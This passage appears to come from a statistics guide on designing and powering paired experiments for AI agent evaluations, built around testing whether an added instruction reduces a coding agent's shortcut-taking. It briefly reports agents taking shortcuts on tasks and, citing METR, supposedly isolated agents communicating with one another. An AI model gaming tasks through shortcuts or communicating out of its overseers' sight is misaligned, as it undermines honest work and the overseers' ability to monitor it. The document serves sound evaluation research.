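One experiment measured power by adding effects of a known size. Each of its 2,000 repetitions split twelve runs of one model at random into two groups of six, then changed "yes" to "no" for a random set of cases in every run of one group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the randomization test detected an added effect of three percentage points every time and one of two points 74.5% of the time. McNemar's test detected them 29.5% and 12.8% of the time.

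Much of this advantage comes from using six times as many runs, so it does not show that McNemar's test is a poor choice when the number of runs is fixed. The 2,000 repetitions also reused the same twelve runs, and Bounite and Iklassov present the rates only as an illustration. They did not plant effects for the matched-key test.

McNemar's test could have a further problem with single runs, since its null hypothesis treats the cases as independent. When the researchers compared runs of an unchanged model under different hash seeds, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 3 of 52 comparisons, or about 6%. These comparisons share runs, so they can neither confirm nor rule out an excess of false positives, and the evidence for an excess is the inflated variance.

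Matching the keys increased the estimated reduction in the rate from 3.2 to 4.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower estimate came from using a separate set of six keys for each condition. The first set happened to give rates 1.6 points higher than the second even without the prompt change, and using the first set in both conditions removed this difference. Bounite and Iklassov then wrote down a final test and ran it with eight new keys. The rate fell under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points, so the p-value was 0.008, or 0.016 after correction for a second comparison.

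Single runs gave reductions of 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with another. Both estimates are within the range that changing the seed alone can produce.

The matched-key test does not randomize between the two conditions, so it is exact only if the symmetry assumption holds. The sharp null, that the change affects no verdict, would be of little use here. If the server gives identical answers to identical requests, a single altered verdict would disprove it. Almost any edit to a prompt alters a few verdicts, and the company needs to know whether they change mostly in one direction.

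None of these tests covers a setting that someone chose and never varied, such as alphabetical order. TARE's worst-case test covers this case by counting every verdict the setting can change as evidence against the effect. The test is so cautious that, for Llama 3.1 8B, it accepted no planted effect, even one of ten points.

An engineer testing the logging sentence can use the same idea without new statistics by choosing a random tool order for each pair of episodes and using it in both runs. That way, one unlucky order cannot affect the whole experiment.

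### Servers and models that drift

A server can be a shared setting too. In another benchmark, two copies of the same server program with identical settings gave different verdicts in 116 of 397 cases, although each copy's own verdicts were always the same when repeated. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the copies had selected different low-level routines when they started, but did not confirm this. If an engineer runs all the treated episodes on one copy and all the controls on the other, the comparison has only one unit in each condition, however many episodes it contains.

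Users of commercial services cannot control this. When Bounite and Iklassov sent identical requests, 13.8% of the verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% of those from Gemini 4 Argon changed between runs. With that much background variation, they could not tell what the hash seed contributed.

A hosted model can also get worse for a while without changing its name, as Claude did in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs whose effects came and went. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), added an older model, Opus 3, to the affected list only on 12 September, the day it announced fixes. Anthropic also explained that its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get that server again. Every task in a ten-task session could therefore be affected.

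*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) recommends recording the model identifier and the time of each run, because a service may change while keeping the same name. Some researchers also stop the experiment if the provider reports a different model. Neither precaution would have prevented the Claude problem, but timestamps would at least let an engineer find the affected episodes afterwards.

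Alternating the two conditions protects against unnoticed drift. Suppose a model deteriorates halfway through an experiment and every later score rises by two points. If 100 control episodes run first and 100 treated ones follow, the drift adds two points to the estimated effect. If the two episodes in each pair run back to back, at most one pair straddles the change, so the drift shifts the estimate by at most 0.02 points. A coin toss should still decide the order within each pair.

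Running both conditions at the same hour on different days is not as good. Tschisgale and Wulff found no overall drift in GPT-4o's answers, but the daily rhythm they reported seemed to vary with the day of the week, so ten o'clock on Monday may be a poor match for ten o'clock on Tuesday.

A company that runs its own model can remove some of this variation through its server software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives the same answer however many requests it processes together. Buying different chips would not help, because models running on CPUs and Google's TPUs are also affected (Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison, 2025). Identical reruns would still depend on the settings the engineer fixed.

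### One grader for every answer

If one AI model grades every episode, its grading tendencies affect all the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two research assistants on 65 questions, using two different models as graders, and applied the same paired permutation test to each grader's scores.

| Grader | Gemini's assistant | OpenAI's assistant | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 | 0.620 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
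| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.039 | 0.219 |

A team using only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have reported a clear winner, but with Gemini 3 Flash it would have reported no significant difference. In the benchmark's original evaluation, graded by Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's assistant scored slightly higher, at 0.703 to 0.693.

Both p-values may be correct, because each concerns only one grader's scores. The graders disagreed on about a fifth of the individual criteria, and they agreed more on which questions were hard than on which assistant was best. If a grader is biased towards one assistant's style, it may score that assistant too highly on all 65 questions. Adding more questions would then make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

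When coin tosses assign the treatment, the danger is a grader that reacts to something other than shortcuts that the treatment changes. Suppose the logging sentence makes the agent explain its work at greater length, and the grader gives lower shortcut scores to transcripts with long explanations. Treated episodes will get lower scores even if they contain as many shortcuts as untreated ones, and the test will correctly detect a difference in scores that has nothing to do with honesty.

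An engineer can check for this by having a second model and a person score a sample of the same transcripts. Because the transcripts are the same, any change in the result must come from the scoring. If the company wants to use two graders in the main analysis, it should decide beforehand to average their scores.

The order in which a grader reads its material can also affect its decisions. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models whether to allow 98 proposed actions, presenting the same evidence in several orders. The most consistent model changed its decision on 7% of the actions, and the least consistent on 91%. When they repeated the same order, at most 4 of 97 decisions changed. A fixed order would apply the same bias to every case, so it is safer to randomize the order separately for each case.

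Ordinary software can be an unreliable grader too. Rua and colleagues submitted each program five times to the coding website LeetCode, whose automated judge reports how long a program takes to run. The slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in one case 8.5 times. They built their own timing system and ran every program on one dedicated machine.

### When episodes affect one another

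Correlated scores do not invalidate a randomization test. Interference is a separate problem, in which one episode's outcome depends on the treatment given to another. It can happen when an agent's memory carries over between episodes, or when agents that share a folder read one another's files. Even without shared information, episodes can compete for the same machine. Ding and colleagues had to discard one episode because two programs tried to use the same network port, and some of their checks failed when the machine was short of memory but passed when it was idle.

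Under interference, an episode's score may depend on every episode's condition, so with twelve separate coin tosses each episode has 2¹² = 4,096 potential scores instead of two. The difference between an episode's score with the sentence and its score without it no longer has a single value, because it can vary with the other episodes' conditions.

The sharp null is still testable because all 4,096 scores are equal under it. The analyst can therefore calculate the test statistic for every assignment, as *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) requires for an exact test. Rejecting the null shows that the sentence changed at least one score, though perhaps only in an episode that did not contain the sentence.

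However, the estimated effect size can be badly misleading. Suppose agents share a notes folder, and only agents without the sentence write down the shortcuts they find. An episode scores 6 if the folder contains such a note and 2 if it doesn't. Every episode would score 2 if the company used the sentence everywhere, and every episode after the first would score 6 if it didn't use the sentence at all. In an experiment that mixes the two conditions, an agent without the sentence soon leaves a note, and all later episodes score 6. The experiment therefore shows almost no difference, although adopting the sentence everywhere would lower the average score by nearly 4 points.

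The error can also go the other way. Suppose the sentence makes agents work longer, which slows the other agents on the server, which then take shortcuts to finish on time. In a mixed experiment, treated episodes might score 3 and controls 5. If all agents had the same instructions, they would compete on equal terms and might score 4 with or without the sentence. The experiment would show a 2-point reduction that disappears once the company adopts the sentence for everyone.

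### Testing for interference

An engineer who suspects interference can test for it, but not by reshuffling all the conditions. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that the hypothesis "other episodes' conditions do not matter" is not sharp. The hypothesis does not specify how an episode's own sentence affects its score, so the analyst cannot fill in the score the episode would have had under the other condition.

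Peter Aronow's solution is to study only some units, called focal units, and to keep their conditions fixed while reshuffling the conditions of the other units. The test statistic may then use only the focal units' outcomes, as *Improving Randomization Tests under Interference Based on Power Analysis* (2022) stresses.

Suppose eight servers each run two episodes at the same time, and a separate coin toss decides whether each episode gets the sentence. The engineer picks one episode per server as the focal one, without looking at the scores, and the other is its neighbour. Four of the eight neighbours turn out to have the sentence. If neighbours don't matter, the focal scores would have been the same whichever four had it, and there are 70 ways to choose four neighbours out of eight. If the four focal episodes whose neighbours had the sentence all scored lower than the other four, the two-sided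 p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029.

This works only if each of the two episodes on a server has its own coin toss. If they form a matched pair, exactly one of them gets the sentence, so the effect of an episode's own condition cannot be distinguished from the effect of its neighbour's.

### Fresh starts and larger units

Preventing interference is better than detecting it. Each episode should start from a clean copy of the environment, with its own folder and no memory, files or stored answers from earlier runs. Episodes that run at the same time can also compete for the machine's resources, which needs a separate remedy, such as a fixed limit on how many run at once. Ding and colleagues allowed at most two grading runs per cluster and gave each its own workspace.

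Isolation can fail even when designers intend it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

Sometimes sharing is part of how the company uses the agent, and removing it would make the experiment unrealistic. The engineer can then assign the sentence to whole groups of episodes. If 60 episodes use 12 shared folders, five to a folder, the engineer pairs similar folders and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which folder's episodes get the sentence. Because the unit is now the folder, the test has six differences instead of 30, and its smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

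Assignment by folder also gives a more useful estimate in the example with the shared notes. When every agent in a folder has the sentence, none of them writes down a shortcut, so the comparison shows nearly all of the reduction the company would get by adopting the sentence. This is true only if folders do not affect one another, and two folders on the same overloaded server might.

### Comparing a system with itself

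A good way to find unexpected dependence is to run the whole experiment with no treatment. Both episodes in each pair get the control instructions, a coin labels one of them "treated", and everything else, including the grading, proceeds as usual. Any significant difference is a false positive. In 20 such experiments, about one should reach the 5% level. If the test works properly and the experiments are independent, four or more would reach it less than 2% of the time.

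A version that needs fewer runs repeats only the control runs to see how much scores vary. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of eight baseline settings three times. It also repeated nine of the treatment settings instead of assuming that they would vary by the same amount. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

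Each rerun should also generate a new response. If the software stores responses to save money, a repeated request may return the old answer, and the two runs will agree perfectly because the second is a copy of the first.

Identical reruns may also understate the noise in a comparison, because a treatment always changes the prompt. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three hosted models the same 150 problems ten times, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of the problems changed result. They then reworded the prompts in four harmless ways, such as putting neutral labels around the request. Average accuracy barely changed, but the models passed and failed different problems.

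Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. These ratios are too high because they compare the spread of differences on single problems with the spread of an average over 150 problems. Dividing by √150, or about 12, corrects this and reduces the ratios to about 0.9, 1.3 and 4.7. A harmless rewording therefore caused about as much variation as a rerun for two of the three models, and several times as much for the third.

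For the logging experiment, the engineer could therefore compare instructions that contain a neutral sentence with instructions that contain no extra sentence. This comparison measures how much any added text changes the scores. It cannot reveal problems that only the real sentence causes, such as agents that stop leaving notes for one another or a grader that reacts to longer explanations. The engineer has to read some of the treated transcripts to find those problems.

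## Whether pairing raises power, and how many pairs to plan

Pairing makes an effect easier to detect when partners tend to get similar scores, because subtracting one score from the other removes the difficulty they share. If partners are no more alike than any two tasks, subtracting removes nothing, and pairing makes an effect slightly harder to detect.

### The variance of a pair difference

Let scores have variance σ² in both conditions, and let ρ be the correlation between partners' scores. The variance of a pair difference is

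σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

If outcomes have variance σ² under each condition and correlation ρ within pairs, the mean of *m* pair differences has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*m*. The difference in means between two unrelated groups of *m* tasks has variance 2σ²/*m*. Pairing thus multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, and the number of tasks needed for a given power by about the same factor. A correlation of 0.5 roughly halves the number of tasks, while a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only about a tenth.

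Statisticians often report the efficiency of a design, which here is the variance without pairing divided by the variance with it, or 1/(1 − ρ). An efficiency of 2 means that assigning tasks by separate coin flips would require twice as many tasks to estimate the effect as precisely.

### Two runs of the same prompt

For yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation depends on how much prompts differ. Suppose prompt *i* leads to a shortcut with probability *p*ᵢ, and each run draws its result afresh. Two runs of one prompt then have nothing in common except *p*ᵢ, so their covariance is the variance of *p*ᵢ across prompts. If *p̄* is the average rate, a single result has variance *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), which gives

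ρ = Var(*p*ᵢ) / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)].

If the agent takes a shortcut 10% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the others, the average rate is 30% and the correlation ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. With rates of 0% and 60%, the average is still 30%, but ρ is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. If every prompt had a rate of 30%, ρ would be zero, so running the same prompt twice does not guarantee a high correlation. Giving both runs the same random numbers, as in coupled generation, can raise the correlation above the value this formula gives.

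Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for AI agents by running most questions 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time. The range was 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that scores from two different frontier models are also correlated, at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks.

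*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found, as a rule of thumb, that the difference between two models' results on a question usually has about the same variance as one model's result. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so setting it equal to σ² gives a correlation of 0.5, near the middle of these ranges. All these figures describe whether answers were correct. Nobody appears to have published the same correlation for shortcuts, so the engineer should estimate it from old logs.

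### Similar prompts are less alike

Two different tasks are less alike than two runs of one task. In the example with rates of 10% and 50%, the correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.11 if the software picks a partner from the correct half of the tasks 80% of the time.

How much pairing reduces the variance depends on how the tasks are matched. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems that share a template and differ only in details such as names and numbers. The success rates of two such problems, each averaged over 16 attempts, had a correlation of about 0.74. Single attempts would be less correlated, because each also varies by chance. Qiu also used results from 129 AI systems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and found that two tasks from the same repository typically had a correlation of only 0.034. Pairing tasks by repository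 alone would therefore reduce the variance by about 3%. When Qiu adjusted for how hard other systems found each task, the correlation fell to 0.012. Most of the small correlation within a repository therefore reflects similar difficulty, which supports matching tasks on past failure rates rather than by repository.

Covariates also limit the gain from pairing. If they explain a share R² of the variation in scores, the scores within a pair have a correlation of only R² even when the pair is perfectly matched on them, so the efficiency cannot exceed 1/(1 − R²). This limit is a useful check on the published results for sequential matching.

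### Simulated experiments with arriving subjects

In their 2014 simulations, Kapelner and Krieger drew two normally distributed covariates for each subject and compared their rule with separate coin flips. The table gives the efficiency of matching relative to coin flips, so a number above 1 means matching was more efficient.

| How the covariates affect the outcome | 50 subjects | 100 subjects | 200 subjects |
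|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linearly | 1.95 | 2.55 | 2.65 |
| Linearly | 2.57 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Linearly, with regression in both designs | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Not at all | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The covariates in the non-linear setting explained 70% of the variance, so perfect matching would have had an efficiency of 3.3. The rule achieved most of that with 100 subjects. When the covariates did not matter, matching did slightly worse than coin flips. With 1,000 simulations, each of these ratios has a chance error of about 6%, so the loss was clearly small but its size is uncertain.

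Regression adjustment, which estimates the covariates' influence and subtracts it, can remove the advantage of matching. If the covariates act linearly, regression after plain coin flips removes the same variation as matching. Matching then adds nothing with 100 or 200 subjects and is worse than coin flips with 50, because the matched design estimates the regression from within-pair differences, and there are only about half as many of these as subjects. In the non-linear setting, matching still had an efficiency of 1.94 with 200 subjects when both designs used regression, because a linear regression cannot fully capture non-linear effects.

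Matching also has a somewhat smaller advantage over stratification than over coin flips. Stratification, another old design, sorts subjects into cells and alternates the two conditions within each cell. In the non-linear setting, matching had an efficiency of only 1.5 to 1.9 relative to stratification with nine cells.

Kapelner and Krieger's later paper reports power directly. Its experiments use 50 subjects and a treatment effect as large as the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how often the randomization test detected that effect in 10,000 simulations. In the first setting, the two covariates are unrelated and have equal coefficients. In the second, they are correlated and one matters far more than the other.

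| Design | Equal coefficients | Equal coefficients, with regression | Unequal coefficients | Unequal coefficients, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 17.0% | 54.3% | 5.9% | 25.1% |
| Matching, covariates weighted equally | 66.8% | 73.1% | 21.8% | 61.0% |
| Matching, weights from raw scores | 71.1% | 76.5% | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| Matching, stepwise weights | 72.4% | 76.3% | 58.9% | 77.5% |

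Matching and regression work best together, because regression removes the linear part of the covariates' influence and matching removes much of the curved part. The curved part has twice the variance of the noise in the first setting and eight times in the second. In the second setting, with 100 subjects and regression, power was 41% with coin-flip assignment and 94% with equally weighted matching.

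These gains are far larger than most experimenters can expect. Kapelner and Krieger chose the equation and the noise so that the designs would differ visibly. Their covariates explain 92% of the variance in the first setting and 99% in the second, far more than real covariates usually do.

### Real outcomes give smaller gains

To test the 2014 rule on real data, Kapelner and Krieger replayed two finished experiments. They shuffled the subjects, ran the rule, and discarded anyone whose actual treatment differed from the one the rule required, which removed about a quarter to a third of the subjects.

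In the trial of a drug for painful bladder syndrome, matching on most of the covariates had an efficiency of 1.07 when the replay included all 224 patients. Matching on the four most predictive covariates raised this to 1.13, and Kapelner and Krieger's later method, which learns the weights, gave 1.10. A linear regression on the covariates explained about 24% of the variance, which implies a maximum efficiency of roughly 1.3, so sequential matching achieved less than half of the possible gain.

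In the beer-price experiment, the 36% saving from matching on the four best covariates corresponds to an efficiency of 1.57. This is suspiciously high, because those covariates explained 21% of the variance in a linear regression and 33% in a more flexible model, which would limit the efficiency to 1.3 and 1.5 respectively. Choosing the covariates from the same data probably inflated the result. In both experiments, the estimated gains were larger in replays with only 50 subjects, but the full-sample figures are safer for planning.

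*Rematching on-the-fly* measured power in simulations that added a constant treatment effect to the actual blood-sugar results of the 512 participants in REACH, a diabetes trial. An experiment using coin flips and an unadjusted *t* test needed at least 177 more participants to match the power of the design with re-pairing, a changing cutoff and three main covariates. The covariates explained 26% of the variance, so perfect matching would be equivalent to adding about 512/0.74 − 512 = 180 participants, and the design came very close to that limit.

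Re-pairing also had more power than assigning people by coin flip and then running a regression on all the covariates. But two designs that keep the groups' covariates balanced without matching similar people had at least as much power. This suggests the extra power came from balancing covariates that predict the outcome, which does not require matched pairs.

Morrison reports the largest gains in an example that combines real covariates from online shoppers with simulated visits to an advertiser's website. Both his rule and the 2014 rule reduced the variance to about a quarter to a third of that under independent coin flips. In large samples, his shrinking radius gave a variance 10–20% lower than the 2014 rule did.

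Part of pairing's gain over coin flips comes from Morrison's estimator, which subtracts the total control score from the total treated score and divides by half the number of units, even when the groups differ in size. Suppose 100 tasks would all score 5 with or without the sentence. Under coin flips, the unequal group sizes would give this estimate a standard deviation of 1 point, while an ordinary difference in means would always be zero. Pairing makes the groups equal in size and so removes this error, which most analysts would never make. Morrison's other simulations used almost no noise, to make the differences between designs easier to see.

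For the coding agent, the simplest alternative to sequential matching is to assign each task by coin toss and adjust for one good covariate by regression, such as the shortcut score predicted from old logs. A randomization test of the regression estimate is still exact. If the prediction is accurate and scores rise linearly with it, this approach loses little power and needs no matching software. Matching is worth the extra work when the relationship is likely to be curved or when the sample is small enough for chance imbalances to matter. The engineer can also combine matching with regression.

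### Noise from prompts and noise from sampling

When the same prompts run in both conditions, the engineer can choose how many prompts to use and how many times to run each one. Miller set out the arithmetic for comparing two models in 2024, and it applies equally to two versions of an instruction. Each score is the prompt's long-run average plus a random part that changes from run to run. With *n* independent prompts and *K* runs of each in each condition, the mean difference has variance

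[ω² + (σ²_T + σ²_C)/*K*] / *n*.

Here σ²_T and σ²_C are the average run-to-run variances with and without the sentence. The remaining term, ω², is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the two conditions. If the sentence lowers the long-run average by one point on every prompt, ω² is zero, even if the prompts differ greatly in difficulty. If it lowers the average by four points on some prompts and has no effect on the rest, ω² is large.

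To detect an average effect δ with 80% power at the 5% level, Miller's formula requires

*n* = 7.85 × [ω² + (σ²_T + σ²_C)/*K*] / δ²

prompts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In his example, the models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and contain no run-to-run noise. He sets ω² to 1/9 and finds that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. But a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, so the answer is 727.

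The same correction applies to Miller's example of repeated runs, which has 198 questions and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. With the corrected ω², going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Miller reports a drop from 13.2 to 7.5.

Wang measured the two sources of noise separately and found that, in paired comparisons, sampling usually contributes more than the choice of prompts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of prompts was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling.

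Averaging repeated runs makes a paired comparison more sensitive. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 12 percentage points to reach the 5% significance level, and a paired comparison with one answer per problem needs about 8. Pairing and averaging many answers per problem reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

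The logging sentence changes one instruction and keeps the same model, so its effect may likewise vary little between prompts compared with the random variation between runs. But Wang's data only measure whether answers are correct, and a sentence that deters shortcuts on only some kinds of task would have a larger ω².

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is a poor way to remove sampling noise. It changes the behaviour under study, and it can turn noise that would average out over repeated answers to the same prompt into differences between prompts, which repeated answers cannot reduce. Miller shows this for a true-or-false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang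 saw a similar shift on a coding benchmark, where lowering the temperature left the total noise about the same.

### More prompts or more runs

With a fixed number of runs, new prompts are at least as good as repeats. If the budget allows *B* = *nK* runs in each condition, the variance is

ω²/*n* + (σ²_T + σ²_C)/*B*.

For a fixed budget, the first term shrinks as *n* grows and the second stays the same. Mustahsan and colleagues give a single-agent example in which the variance between questions is five times the variance between repeated runs. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

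Other studies reach the same conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so its planning method adds questions first and new wordings only when the questions run out. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) compared language models' answers about sneakers and boots. For nearly every model, 20 wordings with five answers each gave higher power than five wordings with 20 answers each.

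The 80% figure for MMLU is consistent with Wang's finding that sampling noise is usually larger. The figure describes one model's accuracy, which depends heavily on how easy the sampled questions happen to be. Pairing removes the question difficulty that both sides of a pair share and leaves only the variation in the effect.

Repeats become worthwhile when the prompts run out or are expensive to make. Suppose writing and checking a new task costs as much as *c* pairs of runs. The best number of runs per condition is then

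*K* = √[*c* × (σ²_T + σ²_C)/ω²].

If a new task costs as much as eight pairs of runs and the sampling variance is twice ω², the engineer should run each task four times in each condition. If the company cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as the 50 jobs its agent does every night, repeats are as good as new prompts because the choice of prompts is no longer a source of error.

The runs need not be spread evenly across tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for dividing a budget between different tasks and repeated runs. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, and uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to achieve the same reduction.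 The method estimates one model's performance, so a paired experiment would need its own version.

Averaging also makes pairing more effective, because it brings each score closer to the prompt's long-run average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the reliability of an average when comparing agent configurations. With prompts in place of configurations, and an effect that is the same on every prompt, the correlation between the averages of *K* runs is

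*K*ρ / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ].

With shortcut rates of 10% and 50%, the correlation rises from 0.19 for single runs to 0.54 for averages of five.

### Prompts that come in groups

A new prompt adds less information if it closely resembles one already in the experiment. Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems in two ways. With 100 different templates, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

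Miller's formula for paired, grouped data allows for this. It adds up the deviations of the pair differences from their mean within each group, squares the totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of pairs:

SE = (1/*n*) × √[Σ_g (Σ_*i* (D_g*i* − D̄))²],

where D_g*i* is the difference for prompt *i* in group *g*. In the earlier example of 40 prompts from four templates, with differences of −3, −1, −2 and +2, the ten deviations in each template add up to −20, 0, −10 and +30. The formula gives √1,400/40 = 0.94. Treating the 40 prompts as independent would give 0.30, less than a third as much. In single-model evaluations, Miller found the grouped standard error to be 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on another. For pair differences the ratio may be smaller, because subtraction removes the difficulty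 that prompts in a group share.

The formula needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole repositories, on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. The intended 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one. With so few groups, earlier results are a better guide. Qiu used results from ten previous systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories would widen the typical spread. The predictions were accurate to within 3% for tasks from two or more repositories.

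### A plan for the logging sentence

Suppose staff send the coding agent about 30 suitable tasks a week, and the software pairs them as they arrive, using the 2014 rule with a threshold of 10%.

The company first decides how large an effect would matter, because the large effects found on tempting tasks are a poor guide to effects on ordinary work. A fall of one point in the shortcut score would justify adopting the sentence.

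Old logs supply the other numbers. The engineer runs the matching software on past tasks, none of which had the sentence, and gets 50 pairs. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, and partners' scores have a correlation of 0.3. For 80% power, the number of pairs is

7.85 × 2 × 2.5² × (1 − 0.3) / 1² = 69,

plus about two more because the experiment has to estimate the variance from its own data. That makes 71.

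With 50 pairs, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could easily be 0.1 or 0.5. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. Its last column adds the five tasks that, on average, the rule leaves unmatched.

| Correlation between partners | Pairs needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 207 |
| 0.2 | 81 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 109 |
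| 0.7 | 32 | 69 |

The engineer plans for a correlation of 0.2, which requires 81 pairs, or about 167 tasks over less than six weeks. If the correlation is actually 0.3, the power will be about 85%. An experiment with two unrelated groups would need 200 tasks, so matching saves about a sixth of the tasks. If the matches are useless, a matched experiment needs only about seven more tasks than an unmatched one.

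Only 3% of the tasks remain unmatched in this plan, but the share depends on how the engineer sets up the reservoirs. Separate reservoirs for eight task families would leave about 40 tasks unmatched and raise the total to 202 tasks. That would add more tasks than matching saves, unless the separate reservoirs also raise the correlation. Counting unmatched tasks as a complete loss is slightly pessimistic, because they still contribute something to the estimate.

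If the agent could repeat its tasks in an isolated environment, pairs of runs on the same task might have a correlation of 0.5. The engineer would then need 52 tasks and 104 runs, which would take less than two weeks to collect, although 52 of those runs would be extra work.

These numbers assume that pair differences are roughly normal and equally variable at every score, but shortcut scores may be mostly zeros with a few high values. The engineer can check the plan by subtracting a known effect from the score of one randomly chosen member of each old pair and counting how often the sign-flip test detects it. Bounite and Iklassov planted effects in a similar way to measure power. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the planted effect has to be larger on tasks with high scores.

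### When the outcome is yes or no

If the reviewer records only whether an episode contained a shortcut, the plan depends on how many pairs will be discordant. Suppose the sentence cuts every prompt's shortcut rate by a third, from an average of 30% to 20%. If the original rates are 10% on half the prompts and 50% on the others, the experiment needs about 255 pairs when both runs in a pair use the same prompt. It needs about 200 if the rates are 0% and 60%, and about 300 if partners are unrelated. McNemar's exact test requires roughly ten more pairs in each case, because its false-positive rate is usually somewhat below 5%.

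Rare shortcuts are a bigger obstacle than a low correlation. A fall from 3% to 2% is also a reduction of a third, but detecting it takes about 3,800 unrelated pairs. If all the shortcuts occur on a tenth of the prompts, at a rate of 30%, the engineer can reduce this to about 300 pairs by running only those prompts. The result then applies only to risky tasks, which may be the ones the company cares about.

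### The penalty for too few pairs

Pairing halves the number of values the test uses to estimate the noise. With six pairs, a *t* test has five degrees of freedom and needs a mean difference of 2.57 standard errors to reach the 5% level. Two unrelated groups of six have ten degrees of freedom and need 2.23. Pairing therefore has to shrink the standard error by 13% to offset the higher threshold, which takes a correlation of about 0.25 between paired outcomes. With ten pairs, the required correlation is about 0.14, and with 30 it is 0.04.

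Pairing further limits the exact test in very small experiments because it allows fewer arrangements. Six pairs allow 64, whereas 12 unpaired tasks split into two equal groups allow 924. With six pairs, reaching the 5% level requires all six differences to have the same sign. In the plan above, where the sentence lowers scores by one point and the pair differences have a standard deviation of about 3, this would happen in only 7% of experiments.

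The number of pairs matters most for training runs, where each pair may cost thousands of dollars and six may seem like enough. If the differences are normally distributed, six pairs give 80% power only when the effect is at least about 1.8 times their standard deviation. Ten pairs give the same power for an effect of about one standard deviation.

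## Looking at results before the experiment ends

The plan for the logging sentence calls for 81 pairs, which take nearly six weeks to collect. Scores come in every day, so the engineer may want to stop after two weeks if the sentence seems to be working.

Sequential matching does not make it safe to look at results early. It assigns tasks as they arrive, whereas sequential testing means testing the data repeatedly as they accumulate. Kapelner and Krieger fix the sample size in advance and compute their exact test once, at the end. Morrison's design does not need a planned sample size, but the analysis is also done only after every score is in.

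### Testing again after every pair

Suppose the engineer runs the ordinary two-sided sign-flip test after every pair from the sixth to the twentieth, and stops as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. Suppose also that all the pair differences have the same size, so that only their signs matter and the false-positive rate is easy to count. If the sentence does nothing, the twenty pairs have 1,048,576 equally likely sign patterns. A single test after the twentieth pair rejects in 4.1% of them. The repeated testing rejects in 111,796 of them, or 10.7%.

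The extra false positives come from lucky streaks that would later have faded. If the first six pairs all favour the sentence and the next fourteen split evenly, an engineer who keeps testing stops at the sixth pair and announces an effect, although the full twenty pairs would have split 13 to 7, which is not significant.

In larger experiments, the rate depends mainly on the number of looks. The figures below use a normal approximation and assume equally spaced looks, with a test at the 5% level at each one.

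| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
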